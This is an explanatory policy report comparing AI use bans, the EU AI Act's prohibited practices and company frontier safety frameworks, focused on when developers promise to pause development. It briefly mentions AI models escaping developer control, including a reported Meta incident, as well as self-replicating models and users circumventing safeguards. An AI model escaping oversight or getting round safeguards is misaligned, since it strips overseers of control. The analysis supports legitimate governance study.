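Some employees left, including the research scientist Alex Turner, who in July published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an account of his attempts to stop the deal. Turner writes that Hassabis insisted the company's principles "haven't changed". The principles still include weighing benefits against risks, but they no longer include the list of banned uses or rule out any use in advance. The engineer Sofia Liguori left in October. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports Google's reply that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles.

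### When the customer chooses the use

A use ban can let a company decide on a type of request before any customer makes it. After the vote on lending, Google's sales staff could turn away the next bank without another meeting, and the committee didn't have to reconsider each time a larger client asked. This works when someone has to propose a particular system, because the proposal reveals the system's purpose.

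A general-purpose model has no such proposal. Google trained Gemini for many uses, and Pentagon staff later decide how to use it, on networks that Google's researchers cannot inspect. One of those researchers told Nolan that this carried "huge risks" because Google had not trained or tested the models specifically for military use. He added that current models are too large and slow to run on a drone, and that he worried more about the precedent for later ones. Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018) quotes the ethicist Irina Raicu asking what responsibility developers keep after releasing a product with both civilian and military uses.

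One answer is to set conditions on a model's capabilities instead of its uses, as in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company updated on the day it announced the new principles. Another is to put the ban on the customer. Google's list bound only Google, but the EU's rule on emotion recognition, for example, can apply to an employer who uses a general-purpose model.

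## Government principles and the European Union's list of banned practices

Unlike Google, governments can write rules for everyone in their territory. But much of what they have published on AI is advice, and most of that advice is based on the assumption that somebody will build the system.

### International principles and the NIST framework

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in 2019. None of its five principles mentions declining to build a system. The closest passage, added in a May 2024 revision, calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", to ensure that systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". A company could comply by installing an off switch. The passage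 doesn't specify who should decide to use the switch, or when repair is no longer enough.

The Recommendation also defines the life cycle of an AI system, from planning and design to retirement. It includes the decision to retire a system in the operation and monitoring phase, but does not include a decision about whether to build one in the planning phase. Organisations are supposed to manage risk in every phase, so an organisation could cite the principles to support rejecting a proposal during planning, but they do not require it to reject any. The advice to governments favours helping trustworthy systems move from research into use. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, although members are expected to do their best to follow them.

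UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) comes closer to ruling systems out. Under the Recommendation, anyone who chooses to use AI should justify the choice, for instance by showing that the method is proportionate to a legitimate aim. A council that wanted a benefits chatbot might conclude that it should hire more staff instead. The Recommendation also states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. But UNESCO leaves its member states to apply the text, so the governments that run surveillance programmes also judge whether those programmes count as mass surveillance.

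The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a voluntary guide. In its "manage" part, an organisation determines whether a system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. If the risk is unacceptable, both should stop until the organisation can manage it well enough.

This is a halt clause, and unlike the OECD's passage, it applies before a system is in use. However, each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk, so two companies could apply the framework to the same system and reach opposite answers. The clause also treats the stop as temporary, which makes sense for a medical program whose unreliable results might be fixed with more work, but not for a system whose purpose is objectionable.

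### Rules for public bodies

Governments have more direct control over the AI that their own departments use. In a memorandum issued under President Biden, the White House budget office instructed federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards, such as testing and impact assessments, to AI that affects people's rights or safety, and to stop using systems that fell short. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum with one that covers "high-impact" AI, but kept the duty to discontinue systems that don't comply. Both let an agency's chief AI officer waive safeguards in some circumstances.

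Both memoranda are firmer than the NIST framework because agencies have to follow them. However, they mainly restrict use, so an agency could spend heavily on a system before finding out that it is not allowed to use it.

The Dutch government's impact assessment for fundamental rights and algorithms starts earlier, requiring officials to explain why they want the system and what problem it should solve before they turn to the data and the design. Some of the abandoned projects in Chappidi and Singh's survey ended at about this point. The assessment gives a sceptical official a chance to object before anyone has spent much money. But the public body that wants the system also carries out the assessment, and a weak justification does not by itself stop the project.

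### The ten banned practices

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is much firmer than any of these texts. It originally banned eight practices. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force in July, added two more. These are marked (ba) and (bb) in the table and have applied since 2 December 2026.

| Point | Banned practice | Main conditions and exceptions |
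|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions | Only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| (b) | Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Same test of harm |
| (ba) | Realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person | Lawful with the person's explicit consent |
| (bb) | Child sexual abuse material | Defences under national law, such as for criminal investigations |
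| (c) | Scoring people over time on their behaviour or personality | Only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None |
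| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety reasons |
| (g) | Using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data; some police work |
| (h) | Live biometric identification by police in public places | Three listed purposes, with prior authorisation |

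*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) distinguishes absolute bans from relative ones. Most of the listed bans are relative in the ordinary sense, because they depend on harm, consent or the reason for using the system. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, accordingly describes applying Article 5 as a case-by-case assessment.

A single word, "solely," narrows the ban on predicting crime. A program that rates people as future criminals from their personality alone is unlawful, but the ban may not apply if the developer adds other relevant information. The Act also exempts software that helps a person assess whether someone was involved in a crime, provided the assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to that crime.

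The ban on scraping faces is the only one in the table without a test of harm or an exception. It also comes closest to regulating development, because it restricts a way of collecting data. A company may still build facial recognition software, but it may not use AI to fill the database by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet.

The ban on live biometric identification, such as facial recognition on street cameras, is the narrowest. It covers only use by or for the police, so a company may build such a system and sell it to the police under the rules for high-risk AI. If national law allows it, police may use the system to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

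Before police use the system, they must assess its effect on fundamental rights, register it in an EU database, and get authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without authorisation if they apply for it within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. No other part of Article 5 explains in this much detail how a use must be stopped, or requires an outside body to approve a use before it begins.

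### Selling, supplying and using

Each ban in Article 5, except the one on live identification, covers three acts. *Placing on the market* means making a system available in the EU for the first time. *Putting into service* means supplying it to a customer for first use, or starting to use one's own system, for its intended purpose. *Use* means running the system, and the organisation that runs it is called the deployer. If the second definition left out a developer's own use, an employer could build an emotion reader for its own staff and argue that it had never supplied the system to anyone.

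The bans on predicting crime, scraping faces, inferring emotions and sorting people by biometric data cover putting a system into service only when this is done "for this specific purpose". This seems to protect a company that supplies general video analysis software if a customer later uses it to infer employees' emotions, though the customer would still be breaking the law.

Article 2 defines the Act's scope. The law applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, and to foreign providers and deployers whose systems' output is used there. Publishing a system under an open-source licence does not exempt it from the bans. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 5 would not have prevented a European equivalent of Project Maven.

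Article 2 also contains two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models that developers create and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other, broader exemption covers any research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, including commercial work. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines include the training stage in the broader exemption.

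### Emotion recognition at work, from laboratory to office

Suppose a software company in the Netherlands wants to detect anger in the voices of call-centre workers so that managers can monitor them. Article 5 doesn't prevent the company from hiring engineers, recording actors and training a model, even if it openly states that aim, because the exemption for development doesn't depend on whether the finished product would be lawful.

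EU data protection law may still make training difficult. If the company uses recordings of real workers, it needs a lawful basis, and companies often rely on their "legitimate interest" in using the data. According to Privacy World, an assessment of whether training can rely on that basis has to consider the deployment stage. A plan to sell a banned product would make legitimate interest hard to argue, so data protection law can discourage training that the AI Act does not prohibit.

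The exemption for development doesn't cover real-world tests, so it wouldn't protect the company if it ran a trial in a working call centre. The amended rules allow companies to test some high-risk systems outside the laboratory, but the bans in Article 5 still apply. A three-week pilot that reads the emotions of real employees would therefore be a problem even if nobody paid for it.

Selling the finished program to an EU employer would break the ban on placing it on the market, and an employer who used it would break the ban on use. The company might then change the product. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) points out that the ban covers only systems that work from biometric data. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that, under the guidelines, this includes keystrokes as well as voices and faces. A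 program that judged workers' moods from their typing rhythm would be unlawful, while one that judged their moods from the words they typed would apparently fall outside the ban, though employees would probably find it about as intrusive.

The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a program for transcribing meetings. If it doesn't, the Dutch company could sell the anger detector as an extra feature of transcription software. But a regulator could reasonably argue that Article 5 bans systems "to infer emotions" without requiring this to be their main function.

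The company could also claim a medical or safety reason. The exception depends on the system's intended purpose, and nearly any employer can describe anger or stress as a health issue. Regulators would need to look at how managers use the scores, because little of the ban would be left if they readily accepted such descriptions. An employer who used the scores to decide on promotions could hardly claim that the program had a medical purpose.

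Article 2 of the Act lets national governments keep or introduce laws that protect workers better than the Act does, so a country could also ban the version that reads typed words. The Act allows collective agreements that are more favourable to workers too, so a union might negotiate a similar ban in some workplaces.

### Why the Act does not ban training

The European Union exempts development because, it says, the law should support innovation, respect the freedom of science and not undermine research. The Act is also a law about products. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that separate national rules on AI could have fragmented the EU's internal market. A law written to prevent this naturally applies when a product reaches the market. The Commission's first yearly review of the banned practices, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*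 (2026), likewise describes them as mainly filling gaps that need "AI-specific market-based rules".

There are also practical reasons to ban certain uses rather than training. The same model could help a doctor assess a patient or help a manager discipline an employee, and its training may look identical in both cases. Banning its use in the workplace preserves the medical use, which a ban on training would prevent. The harm to the employee begins only when somebody measures their emotions. And if the technology is unreliable, research may be the only way to find out whether it can improve.

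For a company that sells only to EU employers, the ban on use has nearly the same effect as a ban on building, because the company would have nobody to sell to. A company with customers elsewhere can still build the system. The Dutch company could train its anger detector in Amsterdam and sell it to a call centre on another continent, as long as nobody used the output in the EU. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, lists the continued export of systems banned within the EU among the problems that still need attention.

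A ban on use also applies only after the company has paid for the system and has a strong incentive to find a lawful description for it. Regulators can manage that problem with an anger detector. It is more serious with a model that is dangerous as soon as it exists, which is why Barnett argued for acting before training. Article 5 was not written to address that danger, and the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models through separate duties and powers.

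### The 2026 ban on "nudifier" systems

The two bans added in 2026 extend to general-purpose systems, which Google's list handled poorly. The bans responded to the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. A provider breaks the bans if it markets a system intended to produce such images without the person's consent or child sexual abuse material.

The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if two conditions are met: the system's design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical changes, and the provider has not installed reasonable and adequate safeguards. An image generator for advertisers could therefore be unlawful even if its maker never intended it to produce such images.

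*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the legislators' explanations, lists safeguards they had in mind, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering its outputs and watching for abuse. Adequate safeguards have to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The provider also has to respond when people find ways around them.

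Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendment through parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in a European Parliament statement. That is accurate for apps built to digitally undress people without their consent, but for a general image generator the amendment is closer to a design requirement, because the provider can make the product lawful by making it safer. Providers rarely have that option under the other bans in Article 5. For example, an anger detector in a call centre would remain unlawful even with better safeguards.

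Even here the legislators did not ban development, and they explained that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. In practice the ban still affects how providers train a model, because abusive images would be difficult to remove from the training data after training has finished. A company that ignored the rule until release might have to retrain the model.

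Anyone who uses such a system breaks the ban only if they use it in order to make the prohibited material. They don't break it by producing that material accidentally or by using a poorly safeguarded generator for lawful work. This puts most of the burden on the company that decides what to release, which is sensible because a user such as an advertiser cannot inspect the training data.

Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that, before the ban, the Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images, such as those made with Grok on the social network X. The investigations had to rely on other laws because the ban did not yet apply.

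### Fines, enforcement and changes to the list

The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €140 million. For companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized, the 2026 amendment reduced the maximum fines for other breaches of the Act but not for banned practices.

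The bans took effect in February 2025, but enforcement began later. The Future of Privacy Forum says the bans became enforceable in August 2025, while the European Commission says the enforcement rules apply from August 2026. Both dates can be right because the Act's provisions on penalties took effect a year before those on market surveillance. In May 2026, the Commission reported that countries were still designating their authorities. For roughly the first eighteen months, therefore, an employer who ignored the ban on emotion recognition had little reason to expect an inspection under the Act.

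The European Union's amendment also divides responsibility for enforcement. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now solely supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. If an employer in France used an American company's chatbot to read the emotions in workers' voices, the AI Office would deal with the American company and the French authorities would deal with the employer. The AI Office can inspect premises, order changes and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. It must publish its decisions on breaches, so outsiders will be able to see how it interprets the bans.

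The Commission's guidelines on Article 5 are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the bans mean. The bans have no expiry date, and changing them takes new legislation. Google could remove its list from a website in a day, but the Commission cannot remove a practice from Article 5 by itself. It can amend the separate list of high-risk uses under certain conditions.

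Legislators can still add to the list, as they did with emotion recognition, which Wolters Kluwer notes was missing from the Commission's 2021 proposal. The Commission must review the list every year. In its first review, it said it would propose a new ban only if an AI practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, Article 5 does not already cover it, and other EU law leaves a gap.

Most of the member states that the Commission consulted saw no need for changes, largely because they had little experience enforcing the existing bans. One suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought existing laws probably covered the risk, but marked it for further monitoring. It also received 547 responses to a 2025 consultation. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed additional bans, and most did not ask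 the Commission to remove any existing bans.

Several respondents wanted to extend the ban on emotion recognition to other sensitive settings, such as migration. A border officer who uses software to judge whether an asylum seeker is frightened or lying has at least as much power over that person as an employer has over a job applicant. The European Commission saw no immediate need to extend the ban because it had no empirical evidence that the rules for high-risk AI would fail to protect people's rights. But those rules do not yet apply to such systems, so nobody can have evidence of how well they work.

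## The Seoul pledge and how companies wrote it into their policies

The EU's list of banned practices leaves companies free to train any model, but at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies accepted a limit on development as well. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, the companies promise, as a last resort, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" when no mitigations would hold its dangers under a set threshold. Mitigations are safeguards, such as changing how a model behaves or protecting its weights from theft.

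The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government had added more organisations to the list by February 2025.

Each company sets its own thresholds. According to a press release from the UK government, the companies would take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". They would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, explaining which risks they would consider intolerable. The companies also judge whether they have crossed a threshold, because the commitments let them continue if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below it. The pledge is strict about what a company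 must do when a risk is intolerable, but a company could comply by setting a threshold that no model is likely to reach.

Nobody enforces the pledge. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). An earlier promise gave some reason to doubt that companies would keep this one. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, four leading developers had agreed to let a government institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the institute that access.

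Taken literally, the words "at all" also require a company to decide whether to build a model before it has one to test. In practice, a framework can usually commit a company only to stopping further development of a model.

### Five current frameworks

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) both date from April 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) appeared in February, and xAI's current policy (2026) took effect on 30 June. Amazon presents its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* as consistent with the Seoul commitments. The table shows the furthest-reaching stop in each policy.

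| Company | Trigger | What must stop | Who decides | Who can amend the rule | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Further development could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, or release would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Development and release (mandatory) | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Meta, with a review at least yearly | Tested safeguards that lower the risk to "moderate or lower" |
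| Google DeepMind | Model reaches a listed capability level and the remaining risk is unacceptable | Release, and some internal use (mandatory); development only if security is inadequate | An unnamed "governance function" | Google DeepMind, with a review at least yearly | A judgement that the risk is acceptable |
| Microsoft | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and release (mandatory) | Executive officers or their delegates decide on release; no one is named for the pause | Microsoft, after review by its Chief Responsible AI Officer | Better methods of mitigation |
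| Amazon | Model reaches a listed capability level and safeguards fail | Release only (mandatory) | Senior leadership | Amazon, with a review at least yearly | Additional safeguards |
| xAI | Risks that xAI has not judged acceptable | Development, release or use (mandatory) | Not named in the clause | xAI, with periodic reviews | A judgement that the risks are acceptable |

Suppose tests during training show that a model could guide someone with no scientific background through making a known biological weapon, and engineers cannot find a safeguard that reliably prevents this. Microsoft would have to pause both training and release. Amazon could not release the model but could keep training it. Google DeepMind could also keep training it, and could use it internally if the weights were secure enough. xAI would have to stop if it judged the risk unacceptable, but its clause does not specify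 any test result that would require that judgement.

Whether Meta would have to stop work on a model would depend partly on how it planned to release it. The test in its framework is whether the company can mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", so Meta might avoid having to stop by proposing a more restricted release of the same model. That could be sensible, because a model offered to a few vetted laboratories is safer than one that anybody can download.

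### Meta's promise to stop development

The first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, was the plainest of the five. Meta (2025) wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". A model reached this threshold if it would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks Meta described, such as breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help. For models at the high threshold, one level down, the instruction was "do not release".

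Meta also set out what it would do if a model appeared to enable an attack. It would pause development, reduce the risk as far as possible and investigate whether any other obstacle would still prevent a catastrophe. If so, Meta would add new attack scenarios to the framework and assess the model again. If not, it would stop developing the model until it found adequate mitigations. Meta could therefore revise its test after a model had failed it. There was a reasonable case for allowing this, since software that can plan an attack may still be useless to someone who cannot get the materials, but no outsider had to agree to the revision.

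Meta's framework of April 2026 repeats the same sentence without "stop development", so Meta now promises only to "implement the measures" in its table of thresholds. The table's label for critical models changed from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations", and its label for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta called the new version "more rigorous" in its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

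That description is partly fair. Meta still says it will stop developing a critical model unless it has completed its risk assessments and tested safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The trigger is also wider than in 2025. A model now counts as critical if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, a lower bar than "uniquely enable", and the framework covers loss of control over an AI system as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The new text names the two officials who assign the risk level, while the old one referred to senior decision-makers.

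However, the table contains a looser condition, that catastrophic risks should be "within acceptable levels", and Meta could rely on that phrase in a dispute. The new wording also changes which commitments outsiders can hold Meta to. In August 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, asking them to pause development. He quoted Meta's 2025 promise, which Meta had replaced four months earlier (Sanders, 2026). He said that AI had reached a critical threshold, but did not argue that any Meta model met Meta's definition of one.

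### Google DeepMind's separation of training from release

Google DeepMind's first framework (2024), published a few days before the Seoul summit, covered the case where a model approached a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready. The company would "put on hold" further deployment or development, or adopt additional measures such as more precise tests. Halting development was therefore an option, but the company did not promise to do it.

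The risk-management section of version 3.1 has no such sentence. Google DeepMind instead lists the conditions under which a model that has reached a dangerous level is acceptable for "further development or deployment". One condition is safeguards against misuse, which the company requires only for external release. For models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal use, but not before further development, even if the model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI.

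The remaining condition on development is that the model's weights must be protected from theft or tampering. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, so a model with poorly protected weights should not qualify for further development. The company can accept a lower level if its protection matches what others apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It doesn't explain what its staff must do with a model that fails the condition.

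One argument for this approach is that a model nobody outside the company can use or steal cannot help an outsider build a weapon. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. Further training may also make the model safer. But the approach relies heavily on the company's security, and it gives up the advantage Barnett saw in acting before a dangerous model exists.

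The framework also does not identify who makes the decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, finds that the update improves the framework overall, but that the new governance section is thin and provides limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

### Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Microsoft comes closest to repeating the Seoul pledge. It writes that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices can address the risk. Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical on dangerous capabilities such as helping to make chemical weapons. A high or critical rating leads to "further review and mitigations", even for a model that can fully automate AI research, and Microsoft would pause only if mitigation fails.

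Microsoft checks for warning signs during the first phase of training as well as after it, so it could pause before it has spent all the money. But the framework mainly governs models that Microsoft develops itself. It also covers another company's model if Microsoft retrains it with more than a third of the computing power used to build it, so it apparently doesn't cover a model that Microsoft only resells. Microsoft has also added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of dangerous capabilities but hasn't yet set thresholds for them, so it is hard to see what would trigger a pause for either.

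Amazon adopted only the deployment half of the pledge. The signatories agreed not to develop "or deploy" an intolerable model, which in ordinary English rules out both. Amazon promises only that it "will not deploy the model" until it has suitable safeguards, and in several places it specifies public deployment. This promise fits two of its three thresholds reasonably well, since they concern outsiders using a model to make weapons or attack computer systems. It is a poor fit for the third, a model that can replace human researchers and build dangerous successors without them, because Amazon could run such a model inside the company without releasing it.

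At Amazon, the team that tests a model reports a dangerous result to the chief security officer, the lawyers and a senior vice-president. Senior leadership then makes a "go/no-go decision" on release. Amazon describes its process more specifically than Google DeepMind does, but the senior vice-president who receives the report is also responsible for developing the model.

xAI writes that it will "only proceed with the development", sale or use of a model if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Read strictly, this is the broadest clause of the five, because it covers every stage and puts the burden of proof on going ahead. The difficulty is the word "acceptable". xAI (2025) described its previous framework as setting out quantitative thresholds, while the risk sections of the new one refer to risk tiers, benchmarks and "overall judgment" without giving figures. The steps that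 xAI lists for making a risk acceptable are limiting features to trusted customers, adding controls for certain users, and repeating the assessment. A separate passage on incidents lets xAI shut down a running system temporarily, but only says that it "may" do so.

### Competitors' models as a reason to go ahead

The Seoul pledge makes no exception for what competitors do, but several of the frameworks in effect make one by measuring marginal risk. Google DeepMind measures a model's dangerous capabilities against a world without generative AI, so a competitor's release cannot change whether the model has reached a threshold. However, when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind considers whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected. If they are, releasing its own model probably adds little risk.

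Microsoft assesses how much a model helps beyond what existing tools offer, and those tools include models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon similarly asks what its model adds to publicly available research and tools. Meta had always limited its framework to catastrophes that people could not already cause with existing tools, but its 2026 version excludes general-purpose AI from those tools. The framework can therefore now cover a danger even if a competitor's chatbot already makes it possible.

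The marginal argument is often correct for any single release. But when many companies reason this way, the first careless release lowers the standard for everyone else, and each later release looks harmless by comparison. Google DeepMind acknowledges a version of this problem, writing that some mitigations work only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund examined Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its commitment to pause, which the company justified partly by what competitors might do. They worried that other companies would use the decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Meta and Google DeepMind published the current versions of their policies within two months, but the timing doesn't show that Anthropic's decision prompted them, and Google DeepMind had already revised its framework twice since 2024.

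### Independent comparisons

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that specialises in testing AI models, describes the companies' policies without grading them. The December 2025 version lists twelve published policies and sorts their contents into shared components, beginning with capability thresholds. This makes it easier to find where each policy covers a given component, but two policies can share a component even when one company promises far more than the other. Four of the five companies discussed here have since replaced their texts, while Amazon appears not to have.

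*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also from December 2025, scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk-management standards for AI and from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Because the list is fixed, readers can check a score line by line. The criteria also measure company promises against what other dangerous industries already do.

The most recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five companies answered. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The index did not cover Microsoft or Amazon. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential,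 so readers cannot tell how much a promise to pause counted towards a grade.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" earlier pledges to pause. The policy texts support "weakened" for Google DeepMind, whose original pledge was already optional. Meta still makes further development of a critical model conditional on safeguards, so "voided" would be too strong. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives, and recommended an independent audit.

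The panel criticised xAI for having no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. It used evidence collected up to 3 June, before xAI's current framework took effect. The new framework makes evaluation a precondition for public release, which addresses the criticism on paper. Without published figures, however, outsiders still cannot tell when a model has failed.

### Signatories without a policy, and whether anyone has stopped

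Some companies signed at Seoul but never published a framework. Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai and Mistral are missing from METR's list of twelve. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and it urged both Z.ai and Mistral to publish a full one. Z.ai nevertheless received a D− for safety frameworks, only one step below xAI, largely because of the Chinese regulations that apply to it. Amazon did publish a framework but left out the promise about development.

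Publishing a framework is becoming less voluntary. California has required large frontier developers to do so since January 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the US state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did, while more demanding bills failed. A duty to publish makes it harder for companies to say nothing, but it may also encourage them to word their promises cautiously.

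None of the five companies is known to have stopped developing a model under its framework. OpenAI, which is not one of the five, announced pauses in 2026. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened. Meta publishes its main safety reports when it releases models, so a model it never released might leave no public trace. Google DeepMind only "aims" to inform governments when a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety.

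An incident at Meta might have tested its clause. According to Sanders, the company reported in 2026, after an internal review, that one or more of its models had escaped its control. The outcomes Meta's framework is meant to prevent include losing the ability to monitor an AI system in operation, and the company promises to update a model's safety report promptly after a major incident. Sanders mentions no pause at Meta and accuses all three companies of "still racing ahead".

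## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from a required pause to a conditional one

In September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It made this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was the first frontier safety framework, according to Williams and Freund. Since a rewrite of the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has to delay a model only in certain circumstances that depend on its competitors.

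### How the 2023 policy worked

The policy relied on capability thresholds, such as knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic called each set of required safeguards an *AI Safety Level*, or ASL, with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. In a post about the later rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says it defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because models that would need them were several generations away.

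Tests determined when a model needed the next level. According to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the early rules required the board to approve the tests in advance and staff to repeat the full assessment after every three months of improvements to a trained model. Staff also had to use 1% of compute to draw out abilities that simple questions might miss, and to leave a sixfold buffer so that the tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous.

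If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment until it could. The only exception tied to other developers was for an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, which AI could help to prevent. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have qualified.

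### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.0, released in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if even one other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. In return, it promised to press the US government to regulate the risk. The exception was in a footnote, but Williams and Freund point out that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

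Version 2.0 also loosened some requirements and tightened others. Anthropic doubled the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed tests. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help now triggered only more testing, not automatic stronger safeguards. But Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could significantly speed up AI research. It also required itself to show that each model was far enough below the thresholds, though this gave its staff more freedom to choose the evidence.

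In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. It also dropped a promise to have the tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. Anthropic considered this promise needlessly complex, but it had guarded against building models faster than the company could write rules for them.

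Version 2.2 followed in May 2025, the same month Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards. It excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop, whereas the previous version had excluded only those working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. That may well be right, but whether a pause was due depended on whether the safeguards were adequate, and Anthropic could change what "adequate" meant shortly before it had to meet the standard.

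Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards are in place that "will keep risks below acceptable levels".

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic removed that sentence in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table that lists, for each dangerous ability, what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

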